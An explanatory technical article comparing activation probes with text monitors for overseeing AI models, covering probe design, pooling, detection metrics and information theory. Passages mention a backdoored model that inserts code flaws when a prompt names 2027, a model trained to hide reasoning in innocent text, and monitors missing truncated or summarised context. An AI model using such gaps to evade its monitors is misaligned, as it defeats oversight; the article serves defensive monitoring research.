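# Practical Advantages of Model Activations over Text for AI Monitoring

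## What does a monitor read when it reads activations?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies that offer one to the public, or let it work on their own computers, often run a second program alongside it, called a monitor, to catch misuse by users and misbehaviour by the model. A text monitor takes as input the user's prompt, the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought), its answer, or the commands it sends to other software and the results that come back. An activation monitor takes as input the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally while processing the text.

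Some developers use both. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google has deployed activation monitors on its public Gemini models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system with activation monitors at "layer 0", a model-based reviewer at layer 1, and human responders at the end.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it works as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. AISI says monitoring matters now because companies use models as agents that browse the internet, run code and carry out long tasks with little supervision, sometimes in critical infrastructure or financial services. The more access an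 agent has, the more damage a mistake or an unauthorised action can do. A monitor can trigger an automatic block or a human review before that damage happens. But many monitoring techniques are new, and AISI considers their limits poorly understood.

One AI agent usually monitors another by reading its actions and reasoning text, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties that make such monitoring possible and found that many are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected, so developers have a reason to consider inputs other than text.

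### From a request to activations

A system administrator and an intruder might both type the request "Scan my server for open ports". The software first splits it into tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. For each token, it then looks up a starting vector, which is an ordered list of numbers.

These vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, and a small neural network then processes each vector separately and adds the result to it. By the middle of the stack, the vector at "ports" also carries information from "scan" and "my server". Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at "server" cannot reflect "ports".

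A model's activations are the vectors it computes at every layer for every token. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers, so it produces about 655,000 numbers per token. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) notes that people can't interpret such lists by reading them. An activation monitor therefore needs another program to turn them into something usable.

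After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

That draw is the only random step. With fixed weights (the numbers set by training) and the same tokens, the model computes the same activations each time, apart from small rounding differences that arise because the order in which a chip adds up a long sum can vary with its load. These differences seldom matter to a monitor, though they can change which of two nearly equal candidates is drawn, after which the texts from the two runs diverge. In either case the drawn token becomes part of the text, so anyone who has the weights and the complete text can recompute the activations.

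Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a monitor for Beam, a model from Reflection AI. They passed recorded conversations through Beam and collected its activations, even when a different model had written the conversation. A theorem called the data processing inequality implies that activations computed this way add no information to the complete text.

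### From activations to a score

A probe is a small classifier that developers train to predict a label, such as "harmful", from activations. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum:

score = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation vector for one token at one layer, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a number that shifts the result. The product w·h multiplies each entry of h by the matching entry of w and adds the products. We can think of w as a direction, and w·h measures how far the activation lies along it. The sigmoid then maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. On one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, such a probe has 8,193 adjustable numbers, compared with about 70 billion in the model.

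The developer trains the probe on examples labeled y = 1 for harmful and y = 0 for harmless, adjusting w and b to reduce the loss −y log(score) − (1−y) log(1−score), which is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The model's own weights don't change. The probe therefore learns the distinction in the labels, including any mistakes. In both Alfano and colleagues' work and *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), the labels came from another language model.

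The developer must also pick a layer. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B after comparing layers on held-out parts of their data, and Kramár and colleagues also used a middle layer of Gemini. A probe can take several layers at once if the developer joins their vectors end to end.

A session of a thousand tokens yields a thousand scores, which the monitor must combine into a single decision about whether to raise an alert. The rule for combining them is called pooling. It is usually applied to the raw sums w·h + b, and the sigmoid is then applied to the result.

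Suppose a raw sum of +3 for every token that looks alarming and −3 for every other token. One ten-token session contains a harmful passage of three alarming tokens in a row. Another is harmless but contains one stray alarming word. The common rules then give these session scores:

| Pooling rule | What it computes | Harmful passage | Stray word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average over all tokens | 0.23 | 0.08 |
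| Maximum | Highest single token | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Rolling mean | Highest average over three neighbouring tokens | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| Attention | Weighted average with learned weights (here ten times as much for alarming tokens) | 0.87 | 0.54 |

The maximum cannot separate the two sessions. The mean separates them only because they are short. If both were extended to a thousand tokens with harmless text, each would have a mean of about 0.05. A rolling mean works well here because its window happens to match the length of the passage. The developer has to guess that length. Kramár and colleagues used windows of 10 tokens by default, while McKenzie and colleagues used 40.

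In attention pooling, the probe learns how much weight to give each token. It learns a second vector q and gives token j the weight exp(q·h_j) divided by the sum of exp(q·h_i) over all tokens. In one example from McKenzie and colleagues, the word "jammer" in a request scored high, but the largest weights fell on "research" and "purposes", so the probe rated the request as a whole low-stakes.

Which rule works best depends on what the monitor is for. McKenzie and colleagues wanted to detect conversations in which an error could do serious harm. Attention pooling, the mean and a softmax average, which weights each token by its own score, worked best, while scoring only the last token did consistently badly. They suggest that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. When an attack is hidden in a long document, most tokens are irrelevant, so Kramár and colleagues used rules based on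 the maximum score. Alfano and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, which carries a running summary from token to token so that each score also reflects earlier tokens. Their probe has about 350,000 parameters, far fewer than the model it monitors.

### Kinds of text monitor

The simplest text monitor is a word-count classifier, also known as a bag-of-words classifier. It uses the same kind of formula as the linear probe, but its inputs are word counts, so it ignores word order. McKenzie and colleagues used one to find and remove training examples whose labels could be guessed from words such as "minor" or "trivial."

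To build a fine-tuned classifier, a developer takes a language model, replaces the part that predicts the next token with a linear classifier, and retrains the whole model on labelled examples. Like a probe, the resulting classifier computes its score from a weighted sum of activations. But these activations come from the classifier's own model, and training changes them to suit the task, whereas a probe has to use the watched model's activations as they are.

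The third kind is a prompted language model, a general-purpose model with written instructions to judge a text. Kramár and colleagues appended each request to a fixed instruction and took the verdict from the model's reply. McKenzie and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to two possible continuations, one calling the request high-stakes and the other low-stakes. The second method produces a graded score, so a developer can make the monitor stricter or more lenient, which a yes-or-no answer doesn't allow.

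A monitor's inputs matter as much as its design. Kramár and colleagues gave theirs only the user's input. According to Taylor and colleagues, language-model monitors for agents may review the agent's actions (its tool calls and outputs), its chain of thought, or both. *Monitoring Monitorability*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, found that monitors with access to the chain of thought did better than monitors limited to actions. A company that rents a model over the internet may receive neither the full reasoning nor the activations, leaving it only prompts, answers and tool calls to monitor.

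Comparisons between activation probes and text monitors can mislead when both are applied only to a model's answer. Attention carries information forward from token to token, so the activations at the answer's tokens also reflect the reasoning that preceded it. The probe therefore has indirect access to that reasoning, but the text monitor does not. If the probe performs better, this extra information may be the reason.

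### How to measure detection

A monitor with a graded score needs a threshold, the score above which it raises an alert. Recall is the share of harmful cases it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise either or both of these rates, but cannot reduce them.

Suppose a monitor scores four harmful sessions at 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and ten harmless ones at 0.70, 0.50, 0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02. At a threshold of 0.55, it flags three of the four harmful sessions and one of the ten harmless ones, for a recall of 75% and a false-positive rate of 10%. At 0.75, it raises no false alarms but catches only half the harmful sessions. Catching all four requires a threshold just below 0.30, which raises the false-positive rate to 30%.

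AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a monitor's performance across all thresholds in one number. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. In the example, the harmful case scores higher in 36 of the 40 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.90. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor gets 1.

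Much of the area behind an AUROC of 0.90 comes from thresholds that no company could use. Even at a false-positive rate of 1%, a service with a million harmless sessions a day would get 10,000 false alerts daily. Partial AUROC counts only the area up to a chosen false-positive rate. Up to 10%, the monitor in the example covers 0.05 of a possible 0.10. Some software rescales partial AUROC so that guessing gives 0.5, which turns the monitor's 0.05 into 0.74, so the figure means little unless the scaling is known. In McKenzie and colleagues' study, the probes reached an average AUROC above 0.91, but at a false-positive rate of 1% the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases.

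Recall at a stated, low false-positive rate is therefore the more useful number for most purposes, provided that the monitors being compared are held to the same rate on the same cases. The false-positive rate also depends on whether it counts whole sessions or shorter passages. Alfano and colleagues set their threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of harmless recorded sessions in a validation set. This is stricter than a limit of 5% of the passages within those sessions, because a long session gives a monitor many chances to raise a false alarm. A threshold set on one collection of harmless text can also produce a different false-positive rate on another.

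### The claimed advantages

If activations add no information to the complete text, any benefit from monitoring them has to be practical. Researchers and developers have put forward six:

- Easier reading: the model's processing may leave a fact in a form that a simple probe can pick up, where the text would require a capable reader.
- Accuracy: an activation monitor may catch more harmful cases than a text monitor at the same false-positive rate.
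- Cost: the watched model has already computed its activations, so the monitor adds only the small expense of the probe.
- Earlier warning: a probe can score every token as the model processes it, and may raise an alert before the harmful text is complete.
- Access to what the model leaves unsaid: Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, expects text monitors to catch less as more of a model's reasoning takes place without appearing in its written output.
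- Robustness: activations may remain a reliable signal when the inputs change or when an attacker rewords a request to get past a text monitor.

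## Can activations contain anything that the text does not?

Activations are computed from the text, so they cannot add information to it. This is the main objection to activation monitoring, but it applies only to a perfect reader, who could learn everything from the text alone. No monitor can do that, so activations may still reveal things a monitor would miss in the text.

### The data processing inequality

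Let X be the complete text of a session, Y the label that a monitor should predict, and h = f(X) the activations, where f stands for the model with its weights fixed. Information theory measures uncertainty about Y by its entropy, H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y). If half of all sessions are harmful, H(Y) is 1 bit. H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty that remains after reading X. The difference, I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), is the mutual information, which measures how much X reveals about Y. The data processing inequality is then:

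I(Y;h) ≤ I(Y;X)

To prove it, take the information that the text and the activations carry together, I(Y;X,h), and split it in two ways. Starting with the text gives

I(Y;X,h) = I(Y;X) + I(Y;h|X) = I(Y;X),

because the text fixes h, so h reveals nothing to a reader who already has the text. Starting with the activations gives

I(Y;X,h) = I(Y;h) + I(Y;X|h) ≥ I(Y;h),

because information is never negative. Combining the two gives the inequality.

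The same proof applies to a monitor that reads both the text and the activations. Since I(Y;X,h) equals I(Y;X), adding the activations gives a perfect text monitor no more information about Y.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) derives a version of this result for accuracy. It compares the best possible monitor of a model's prompt and written reasoning with the best possible monitor that also has the activations. The second monitor is at least as accurate, and its advantage is at most √(2·I(Y;h|X)), where X is now the prompt and reasoning. The advantage is zero if the text determines the activations. Otherwise, the bound permits an advantage of ten percentage points with only about 0.007 bits of extra information.

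### Do activations lose anything?

The inequality allows activations to carry less information than the text. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that they carry the same amount. They studied BERT, an early language model from Google, and labels such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. Their argument needs one assumption, that no two inputs ever produce the same activations. Then some function g turns the activations back into the sentence. Computing g is also processing, so the inequality applies twice:

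I(Y;X) ≥ I(Y;h) ≥ I(Y;g(h)) = I(Y;X)

The two ends are equal, so everything between them is too. Pimentel and colleagues considered the assumption mild because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, so two sentences would be extraordinarily unlikely to share a vector. They set aside computers' limited numerical precision.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that models that generate text from left to right, which include most current chatbots, are almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts give different final-token vectors. The distance between two prompts' vectors is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, as a curve drawn on a sheet of paper has no area. Nikolaou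 and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights for which the distance isn't zero. Random starting weights therefore fall outside the zero-distance set with probability one. A step of gradient descent can't map a region with volume into a set without any, so training doesn't make two prompts share a vector either. Someone could still cause this deliberately, for instance by giving two vocabulary items the same starting vector.

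They also looked for collisions in trained models. Among 100,000 prompts, which make about 5 billion pairs, they found none in any model or layer. The closest pair in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart, a thousand times their threshold for a collision. For GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, they then took the ten prompts whose vectors were closest together, added every possible next token to each, and found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

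An algorithm called SIPIT recovers text from the activations of every token at one layer. It works from left to right. At each position it tries candidate tokens, runs the model on each, and keeps the one whose activation matches the original. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's activations in an average of 28 seconds. Trying candidates in random order took more than an hour. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that a company that stores activations is in effect storing its users' words, and that data-protection rules should treat activations like text.

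The theorem applies to exact real numbers, but computers round numbers. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) notes that the proof does not cover low-precision training or hard limits on the size of updates. Rounding the activations can also make two vectors identical if it moves each by at least half the distance between them. Using 100,000 texts and models from the Llama-3 and Qwen families, von Strauss found no collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits per number, but found a few at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none in 4-bit models, but they rounded the weights, not the activations.

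Two vectors can also be distinct but too close to be useful. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, prove that the final vectors of a sequence and the same sequence with its last token repeated get arbitrarily close as the sequence grows. At some length, the difference is too small for the number format to represent. They saw related failures in Gemini 1.5, a Google model, which began to answer "one" at about 300 digits when asked for the last digit of a row of ones ending in a single zero.

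This affects a monitor that scores every token less than one that reads only the last vector of a long session, because the earlier vectors still hold some of the information. For a reader with unlimited compute, the complete text and the activations of all its tokens are practically equivalent, and if there is a small difference, the text contains more information.

### Information that a limited reader can use

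*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts with the example of an intercepted encrypted message. If the encryption key is public, a reader with unlimited computing power can recover the plain text from the encrypted text, so the two have the same mutual information with anything we might want to predict. But real readers have limited computing power, so they would rather have the plain text.

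Their remedy is to put the reader into the definition. Let V be the set of prediction rules that a reader is able to apply. A rule f takes an input x and gives a probability f[x](y) to each label y. It can also make a prediction with no input, written f[∅]. Then:

H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any rule in V achieves

H_V(Y) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[∅](y) that any rule in V achieves

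I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

The last quantity is called usable information, or V-information. Its definition requires that the reader be free to ignore the input, so it is never negative. If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

The quantity being averaged is the loss that developers minimise when they train a probe, expressed in bits. This makes usable information fairly easy to estimate. Developers can train one classifier with the input and another without it, then compare their average losses on held-out examples. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) did this in *Data Checklist* with DistilGPT2, a small language model, on tweets that people had labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The tweets held 0.649 bits of usable information about the label, and the offensive words alone held 0.563 bits.

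Processing can increase usable information, so usable information does not obey the data processing inequality. If t is the decryption program and V is a set of ordinary language-processing rules, then I_V(t(X)→Y) is greater than I_V(X→Y), which is close to zero. Xu and colleagues write that computation creates usable information, while Zhang and colleagues write that it only makes existing information more usable, though the difference is partly one of wording. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) side with the first description in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. One of their examples is AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play at board games from the rules alone. By the classical measures it learned almost nothing, because the rules and the training procedure are both short and everything else followed by computation. Finzi and colleagues therefore define information relative to how much computing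 the observer can do.

Processing can also make information harder to use, as encryption does. The theory does not guarantee that a language model's layers will make a particular label easier to predict.

### The exclusive-or example

Suppose a hosting company has two customers, A and B, and an AI agent runs network scans on request. Let x₁ be +1 if the person asking works for A and −1 if they work for B. Let x₂ be +1 if the target server belongs to A and −1 if it belongs to B. All four combinations are equally common. A scan is unauthorised (Y = 1) when the person works for one customer and the server belongs to the other, a relation known as "exclusive or".

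A linear reader computes s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and passes it through the sigmoid. The label t is +1 for an unauthorised scan and −1 for an authorised one, so t = −x₁x₂. The loss on one case is log₂(1 + e^(−ts)). Since x₁ and x₂ are always +1 or −1, t·x₁ equals −x₂ and t·x₂ equals −x₁. Both average zero over the four cases, and so does t, so the average of ts is zero whatever the weights are. The loss curve bends upwards everywhere, so the average loss can't be lower than the loss at the average ts, which is log₂(1 + e⁰) = 1 bit. A reader with no input also has a loss of 1 bit, so the linear reader does no better with x₁ and x₂ than without them.

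If we add the product x₁·x₂ as a third input, the reader can put a weight of −5 on it and zero on the other two. Its loss falls to about 0.01 bits, and larger weights bring it as close to zero as we like.

| Reader | Usable information in (x₁, x₂) | Usable information in (x₁, x₂, x₁·x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Linear, but able to multiply inputs first | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Unlimited | 1 bit | 1 bit |

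A word-count classifier has the same limit as the linear reader with two inputs. It can detect who is asking and whose server it is, but it cannot determine whether they match. A language model may compute this somewhere in its layers, and a linear probe can then read the result from the activations.

Accuracy can be above 50% even with zero bits. A linear rule that flags every scan except those where both the person and the server belong to A is right in three cases out of four. It catches every unauthorised scan but flags half of the authorised ones. The AUROC of any linear score on these two inputs is still 0.5, the same as guessing.

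This shortcut complicates the evidence on whether real models compute such combinations. The forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* reports that linear probes could read the exclusive-or of unrelated facts from the activations of LLaMA-2-13B, even where the model had no obvious use for it. A commenter who tried something similar on a different model found that probes got over 90% on each fact separately but at most 75% on the exclusive-or, which is no better than the shortcut. Another commenter suggested that a model may compute one fact slightly differently depending on whether the other is present, which would let a probe detect the combination even if the model had no need for it. So the activations may not contain a useful combination, and the model may not use one that a probe finds.

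### The advantage depends on the reader

In the table, the activations' advantage over the text is a full bit for a linear reader and zero for one that can multiply. The same thing happens in general. Let V be the rules available to a probe and W those available to a text monitor, and assume that both can at least predict the overall share of harmful cases. Then

I_V(h→Y) ≤ I(Y;h) ≤ I(Y;X),

while I_W(X→Y) can only rise towards I(Y;X) as we add rules to W. For a fixed probe, the advantage over the text monitor shrinks as the text monitor gets stronger, and in the limit it disappears or turns into a disadvantage.

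A report that a probe beat a text monitor is therefore incomplete unless it describes the text monitor. If a probe beats word counts, the label probably depends on more than vocabulary. We can conclude little from this about how the probe would compare with a large prompted model, which can work out whether the person and the server match. A text monitor with access to the watched model's weights could even run a copy of the model and probe that. It would then match the activation monitor exactly, but it would have to repeat all the computation.

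### Readers that learn from few examples

The definition of usable information assumes that the reader finds the best rule in V. A real monitor has to learn its rule from a limited number of labelled examples, and examples of serious misbehaviour tend to be scarce.

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, describe a reader that starts with some beliefs and updates them on a dataset d. They define its information as

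I_θ(X→Y | d) = H_θ(Y | d) − H_θ(Y | X, d)

Here each H_θ is the reader's average loss on real cases after learning from d, with or without the input. The reader may not have found the best rule, so the difference can be negative. Suppose X and Y are two independent coin flips, but the reader starts out assigning a probability of 2/3 to a match. Without X, it predicts 50–50 and its loss is 1 bit. With X, its loss rises to about 1.085 bits.

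They observed the same effect with real activations. They trained probes to label grammatical relations between words, using datasets that ranged from a single example to a whole annotated corpus. With few examples, probes using activations from BERT and two related models predicted worse than if they had ignored the input, because a probe with so many inputs fits chance patterns in the data. With all the English data, activations from ALBERT, one of these models, were the most informative input they tested.

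Another of their comparisons isolates ease of learning by representing each word with either a fixed vector of random numbers or a vector that an earlier program, fastText, had learned from text. Both vectors identify the word, so they contain the same information in the classical sense. Probes learned much faster from the fastText vectors and only slowly approached the same level with the random ones.

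With unlimited data, Pimentel and Cotterell's measure converges to usable information, or to ordinary mutual information if the true probabilities are among those the reader can represent. Their account adds a second possible advantage of activations over text, which is that a probe may need fewer labelled examples to reach a given accuracy. It also adds a possible disadvantage, because even a linear probe on a large model has thousands of weights, and a few dozen examples of harmful sessions may not be enough to set them well. A prompted language model needs no labelled examples, though its general knowledge may not fit the developer's definition of harm.

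### When the monitor sees less text than the model did

So far X has been everything the model processed. If the monitor gets only part of it, X′, the theorem no longer limits the activations, because X′ doesn't determine them. I(Y;h) can then be larger than I(Y;X′). This happens in at least three ways:

- Hidden prompt: the company that builds a product on a model usually writes instructions that come before the user's message. If they tell the model to recommend one brand of medicine, a monitor that sees only the user's question and the answer may find nothing wrong.
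- Truncated context: an agent's session may be too long for the monitor to read in full. A command to delete a database looks routine to a monitor that never saw the user forbid it several hours earlier.
- Summarised reasoning: some companies show customers a summary of a model's chain of thought in place of the original, and the summary may omit the relevant step.

In each case the activations at later tokens can contain information about the missing text, so a probe may beat the text monitor by a wide margin. But the probe's advantage comes from access to more text, and a strong enough text monitor would close the gap if it were given the missing part. Confidentiality is a poor reason to share the activations instead of the text, because anyone who has the activations and the model's weights may be able to reconstruct the text.

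How much a monitor needs the model's reasoning depends on the label it predicts. Anwar and colleagues consider labels that depend only on the prompt and the model's output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. For these labels, a perfect monitor that has the prompt and the whole output gains nothing from the reasoning. The reasoning could still matter for labels about motive, or when the monitor must predict the label before the output exists.

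In the opposite case, a monitor sees the reasoning but not the output. Its accuracy is then at most √(2·I(Y;O|X,Z)) below that of a perfect output monitor, where O is the output and Z the reasoning. The gap can be large if many outputs are still possible and the label depends on which one the model produces. In their example, a chain of thought correctly describes a recursive algorithm, but a detail of the later code decides whether the program runs out of memory. If that detail depends on a random draw that hasn't happened yet, the activations don't contain it either.

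They also calculate how much information a given accuracy requires. If a yes-or-no label is still a 50–50 guess given the prompt, the rest of the text must supply at least 0.119 bits for 70% accuracy, 0.531 bits for 90%, and 0.919 bits for 99%. A summary that keeps the gist of the reasoning may supply enough information for 70% accuracy but far too little for 99%.

A text monitor can also use information that is absent from the activations because the model never received it. This may include the user's earlier sessions, reports from other customers, or the result of a command that the model issued just before its session ended.

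### Labels about what the model will do

Some labels concern the model more than the text. A developer might want to know, before the model writes any code, whether it is about to insert a security flaw. The prompt and the weights together determine the probability of every continuation, but a text monitor usually has only the prompt.

Suppose a company has received one of two versions of a model and can't tell which. The ordinary version writes sound code. An attacker has trained the other to insert a flaw whenever the prompt gives the year as 2027. If both versions are equally likely and the prompt contains that year, the text leaves one bit of uncertainty about whether the model will insert a flaw. The two versions have different weights, so their activations on the same prompt can differ, and a probe may be able to tell them apart. This is consistent with the data processing inequality.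 The activations are now a function of both the text and the weights, θ, so the limit becomes I(Y;h) ≤ I(Y;X,θ).

The probe's developer needs examples of both behaviours to learn which differences in the activations reveal this bit, and a company that has only seen the ordinary behaviour has no examples of the other. A text monitor can also learn to predict the model's behaviour without access to the weights, given enough records of what this particular model did after similar prompts. But those records would have to include prompts that mention 2027, and the company may have no reason to suspect that year.

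Anwar and colleagues quantify this kind of ignorance by splitting the errors of a monitor that reads the chain of thought into two parts. The information gap measures how far the monitor's predictions of the output are from the model's actual probabilities. The elicitation error measures how badly the monitor would judge the output even if it could see it. A monitor that assigns a 50% chance to an action the model takes 90% of the time has an information gap of 0.531 bits.

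If the monitor uses the watched model itself to predict the output, the information gap is zero. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to hide its reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and the model was its own best monitor. For current models, though, they expect elicitation error to be the larger part, because these models have little ability to hide reasoning this way. If they are right, most failures of text monitors come from misjudging information that is already in the text, and a stronger text monitor could correct many of them without access to activations.

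Neither kind of monitor can predict the random draws. If a model complies with a request in 60% of runs, and the outcome depends on tokens that the software hasn't drawn yet, any monitor that has to decide before then is left with about 0.97 bits of uncertainty.

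## Does the model's processing make facts easier to read?

Activations can't add information to the text, but they can put it in a form that a simple reader can use, as the product x₁·x₂ did for the linear reader of scan requests. We can't determine from theory alone whether real models do this for the labels that monitors need, so researchers measure linear readability, the degree to which a linear probe can recover a label from activations.

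The activations for each request are a list of thousands of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A linear probe divides this space with a flat boundary. If harmful and harmless requests form interleaved clusters, no flat boundary separates them well, however many examples the developer labels. Each layer of the model moves the points, and after enough layers most of the harmful requests may lie on one side of a flat boundary.

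### Probing layer by layer

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced this measurement for networks that recognise objects in images, in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They illustrated the idea with a photograph of a lion beside a hex dump, the same picture written out as rows of hexadecimal digits. The digits contain all the information in the photograph, but a person couldn't quickly recognise the lion from them.

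For a layer k with activations h_k, their probe computes softmax(W·h_k + b), which extends the sigmoid formula to many categories. The trained probe's error shows how well a weighted sum of that layer's activations can separate the categories.

ResNet-50 sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. A probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time, barely better than guessing. The error fell to 94% after the first block of layers, 77% after the eighth, and 31% after the sixteenth and last, rising only once, by one percentage point. No layer held more information about the photograph than the pixels did, but the probe, which only computes weighted sums, could use far more of that information after the last block.

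The same pattern may not hold for a monitor's labels. Training pushed ResNet-50 towards this pattern because its last step is a linear classifier for the same 1,000 categories. A language model is trained mainly to predict the next token, so a label such as "harassment" may be easiest to read before the last layer. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) compared layers of a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o and got the best results about 75% of the way through the model.

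Facts can become easier to read from one layer to the next even when the network has learned nothing. Alain and Bengio also probed a small network for recognising handwritten digits before training it, and the probe's error fell from 8% to 2% across layers with random weights. Mixing the inputs at random and then applying a simple nonlinear step gives the probe more combinations to include in its weighted sum, and some of them are useful.

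### Measuring what activations add

Suppose a probe labels 95% of requests correctly. If the harmful requests in the test set mention weapons and the harmless ones mention recipes, a classifier that only counts words might also get 95%, and the model's processing would have added nothing. Researchers therefore need to compare a probe's score with the score of a classifier that uses only simple features of the text.

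The obvious comparison is to subtract one score from the other, but Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that this can mislead. Their alternative trains one probe on the baseline features B together with the activations h, and another on B together with a row of zeros:

gain = Perf(B, h) − Perf(B, 0)

Perf is the score on held-out examples. The zeros only keep the two inputs the same length.

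Suppose a test set has 100 requests, half of them harmful. The words are enough to label 80 of them correctly but don't help with the other 20. A word-count classifier gets those 80 right and ten of the 20 by chance, so it scores 90%. Suppose also that the activations at some layer are enough to label exactly those 20 but give no usable information about the other 80. A probe on the activations alone gets the 20 right and 40 of the 80 by chance, so it scores 60%.

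Subtracting the 90% accuracy from text alone from the 60% accuracy from activations alone gives −30 percentage points, which makes the activations look worse than useless. A probe with both inputs gets all 100 cases right, so conditional probing reports a gain of ten points over text alone. The first figure is relevant to a developer who must choose between the two monitors, and the second is relevant if the developer can combine them.

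If Perf is the negative of the average loss, the gain estimates the usable information that activations add to the baseline. Hewitt and colleagues measured this gain for each word's part of speech in ELMo, an early language model with a layer that looks up each word separately, followed by two layers that take context into account. Subtracting the lookup layer's result from each contextual layer's result gave a gain of 0.20 bits for the first contextual layer and 0.16 bits for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. So about half of the second layer's apparent loss was information that the word itself supplies, and the second layer still held about nine-tenths as much information from context as the first. In RoBERTa, a later model with twelve contextual layers, part-of-speech information also seemed to fade with depth until they used conditional probing. For sentiment and for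 the names of people and places, conditional probing changed the results little.

Conditional probing has no upper reference point, so a gain of ten points could be all that was possible or a small part of it. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, adds one:

normalised score = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the best score from a stated set of simple features, such as word counts, and the ceiling is the best possible score from the full input. Garg calls the difference between them the headroom. The normalised score is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers.

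With the word-count floor of 90% and a ceiling of 100%, a probe that scored 96% would recover (96 − 90) / (100 − 90) = 0.6 of the headroom. If word counts did no better than chance on the test set, the floor would be 50% and the same probe score would recover 0.92. If word counts also scored 96%, the probe would recover none of the headroom.

The probe that scored 60% in the earlier example gets −3, because this formula still uses the score from activations alone. Garg also gives a conditional version with the combined probe's score in the numerator, which gives the example a perfect score of 1. If the floors and ceilings are exact and the predictors are ideal, the simpler formula can understate what activations add beyond the floor but never overstate it.

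The floor and the ceiling can both change from one dataset to the next. Garg trained small models to combine the results of several scientific studies, a task for which both are known exactly. When the data became noisier, the ceiling for one hidden quantity fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but it recovered a similar share of the headroom, 78% before the change and 82% after it. The conditional gain, estimated with linear readers, roughly halved. Either drop alone would have wrongly suggested that the model had failed. A developer whose probe does worse on new traffic should check whether the floor and ceiling have moved, because a text monitor may have lost just as much.

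Nobody knows the exact ceiling for harmful requests, so a developer would have to estimate it with the best text reader available. If that reader is weak, the estimated ceiling is too low and the probe looks better than it is. A weak floor has the same effect. Garg advises researchers to choose the floor before seeing the probe's score and to report several floors of increasing strength where no single choice is obvious.

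### Four published claims

Garg used this method to check four well-known studies of what language models represent, all of which had reported high probe scores. Garg computed a floor for each study from surface features of the input and set the ceiling at 1. Setting the ceiling at 1 can only lower a positive normalised score. Some of the scores are R², the share of the variation in a quantity that the predictions account for, and the rest are accuracies.

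| What the probe predicts | Measure | Floor | Probe | Share of headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | R² | 0.61 | 0.91 | 77% |
| Location of places in the US | R² | 0.46 | 0.86 | 75% |
| Location of places in New York City | R² | 0.33 | 0.36 | 4% |
| Othello board, black or white (linear) | Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.74 | Below the floor |
| Othello board, mine or theirs (linear) | Accuracy | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |
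| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | Accuracy | 0.49 | 0.97 | 94% |
| Truth of negated translations, after training on cities | Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.99 | 98% |
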